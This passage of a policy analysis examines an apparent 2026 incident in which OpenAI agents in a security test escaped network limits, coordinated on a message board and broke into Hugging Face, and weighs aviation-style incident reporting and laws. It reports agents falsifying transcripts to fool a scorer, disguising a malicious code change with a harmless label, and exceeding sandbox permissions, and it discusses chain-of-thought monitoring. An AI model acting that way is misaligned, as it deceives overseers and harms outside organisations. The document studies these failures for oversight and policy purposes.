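The repairs after 20 July went much further. OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym, locked away the research model and began rebuilding its test systems with several independent barriers. It also extended automatic monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing, where it had mostly been absent. The system is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes, and they should pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but its designers had already studied this failure, and the monitoring may still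 miss different ones.

The next incident came on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that month that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The barriers had failed again, though the consequences appear to have been much smaller. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, whereas in June its staff had let a suspicious test continue.

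Large numbers of agents make complete prevention difficult. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software it gives customers. If 20,000 agents take a test and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out, 20 will do so on average. A hundredfold improvement cuts that average to 0.2, which still leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one breaks out. Over ten such tests, the chance is about 86 percent. If an agent that breaks out can leave instructions for the others, whether any agent succeeds matters more than the average number that would.

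### Evidence that the agents could alter

Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find.

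The two reports appear to contradict each other on whether agents altered records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They may be referring to different records. But the outside investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither group has the NTSB's role of determining what the evidence shows.

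Other evidence was missing. Containers, the isolated environments in which agents run, sometimes reset and wiped the latest part of the record. The investigators estimate that this removed 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the message board. Some transcripts ended early, and a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not discover. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them from the occasions when an agent checked the clock.

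An agent's own explanation is useful but may be wrong. After a reset returned it to an earlier state, one agent was puzzled to find messages that it had written but did not remember. Others described their actions misleadingly, including one that labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "Temporary CI network diagnostics". Agents were much more candid in their chains of thought, and the investigators found no sign that they had falsified them. The investigators aren't sure why the agents were candid there, since a scorer able to read everything would have seen the reasoning too. If future models learn to disguise their reasoning, investigators will lose their best source of evidence.

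### Investigating agents with agents

Most of the transcripts were extremely long and nobody could read them all in six days, so the investigators gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and then checked what they could. These AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one reported on the mislabelled change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the label was deceptive.

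GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5 percent of the agents involved were copies of it, and the rest were copies of the research model. The investigators say they noticed no deliberate deception by their analysts but could not rule it out. This case illustrates why the federal guidance of October 2026 recommends a model from a different family for such work.

### What a rerun can and can't show

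An AI system still exists after it fails, so OpenAI could build a new test of the same tendency and change one condition at a time. It could also run its customer safeguards on the recorded actions to see what they would have flagged, and search millions of training records for the first signs of the behaviour. The NTSB can put a crew in a simulator, but it can't bring back the same pilots with the same memories or replay their years of training.

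Rerunning a model provides limited evidence about an incident. The model's outputs vary from run to run, so if a behaviour appears once in 1,000 runs, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The July attack also grew out of exchanges among hundreds of agents, so rerunning one agent alone would leave out much of what influenced it. Even a perfect rerun shows only that the behaviour recurs, not what caused it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, lists the difficulty of working out underlying causes from what people can observe.

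The outside investigators could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented the experiments that would have helped most. A later inquiry could run the model in a properly isolated laboratory if OpenAI keeps a copy and agrees.

### Ten weeks of warnings

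OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026), which is fast by the standards of ordinary breaches. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show that the longer delay came before it made the connection.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first request for help from other agents |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
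| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
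| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although another team had seen agents using one in May.

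As with the Washington controllers, people close to the danger had noticed it, but the information did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the activity. OpenAI's remedy is a single procedure that specifies which behaviours staff must escalate and who may halt a test. An aviation-style system would also let worried employees report outside the company.

### A reporting exchange modelled on aviation

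Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of technology companies proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft plan on 4 August. Contributors to the plan included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. Members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them.

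According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.

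The draft also says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", which avoids the argument over whether an agent meant harm. A company could not cite its model's belief that it was in a simulation as a reason not to report an event.

If these deadlines had applied to OpenAI from 20 July, it would have met the first easily. The 30 days would have ended on 19 August, a week before it published its technical report, though it had given some details in a conference talk on 5 August. So the timetable is demanding but realistic for a large company. A small company that had to hire investigators might struggle to meet it.

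Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the scheme follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). He also compared an agent's *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, to a flight recorder. These are separate parts of aviation safety, since ASRS relies on people's accounts rather than recorders. AI needs both accounts and recordings, but the harness will serve as a recorder only if agents can't tamper with its records.

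SAFE also offers companies no legal safe harbour like the protection that persuades pilots to report to ASRS. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot who recalls filing such a report calls that protection the heart of the system. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and people wanted to share. Security companies do exchange information about attackers, but a company that reports its own agent is giving evidence about itself.

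Confidentiality would also be hard to maintain. Bellovin's point about Equifax applies even more strongly here, because only a few companies train the most capable models and an unusual incident could immediately identify the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two most obvious candidates, do not belong to the alliance behind SAFE, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### What the law requires

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response*, by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body for AI developers), uses "incident reporting" only for formal notice to a government. It treats telling a victim as part of incident response. The distinction is useful because a company can do one without the other.

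| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The state | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, which a voluntary code turns into 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

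California's narrow definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, and no one has reported any from the Hugging Face break-in. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The falsified transcripts might fit, but a lawyer could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and that the risk of catastrophe had not changed.

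The European code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. But the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the exemption may not cover the whole incident.

Fixed lists also go out of date. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that new abilities can emerge after release and cause kinds of incident nobody anticipated. Few legislators would have thought to list a message board run by agents. SAFE's broader duty to report near misses might have covered the events of late May, when agents used other people's exposed login details to act on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence linking those events to the July attack.

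None of these deadlines would have led OpenAI to warn Hugging Face sooner. They start when the company learns of an incident, and OpenAI did not learn of this one until a week after the attack had ended. Even a rule requiring immediate disclosure would apply only once the company knew. Such a rule could also reward inattention, since a developer that monitors its agents poorly has less to report. Deadlines are therefore most useful when developers must also monitor for such events and keep records of them.

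### Candour and liability

OpenAI published a fairly frank account without legal protection. It admitted that staff had let a suspicious test continue and that training had rewarded some of the behaviour. This is evidence that companies will sometimes disclose incidents even when the law doesn't shield them. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and held some of the evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. It could much more easily have kept quiet about a near miss that affected nobody outside the company.

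The opposite worry is that protecting incident reports from use in court lets careless developers escape liability. Hugging Face's only contribution to this attack was having flaws in its systems, as most companies do, but it had to investigate and repair the damage. Barring all of OpenAI's report from court would shift more of that cost to Hugging Face.

Aviation's compromise would suit this case fairly well. Courts could use the facts, such as the date of each alarm and what staff did about it, but not the investigators' opinion on why the attack happened. Engineers could then speak freely about causes without their statements deciding the company's liability. Immunity for individual reports could follow the FAA's rule for pilots.

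Immunity from lawsuits would do little about the restrictions in July, however, because OpenAI limited the questions and removed some technical details to protect its intellectual property. An investigator would need a legal right to the evidence to answer the questions about training and management. The NTSB has that right, and Senator Markey's bill would give it to the board it proposes. The published report could leave out trade secrets, as long as someone other than the company decided what counted as one.
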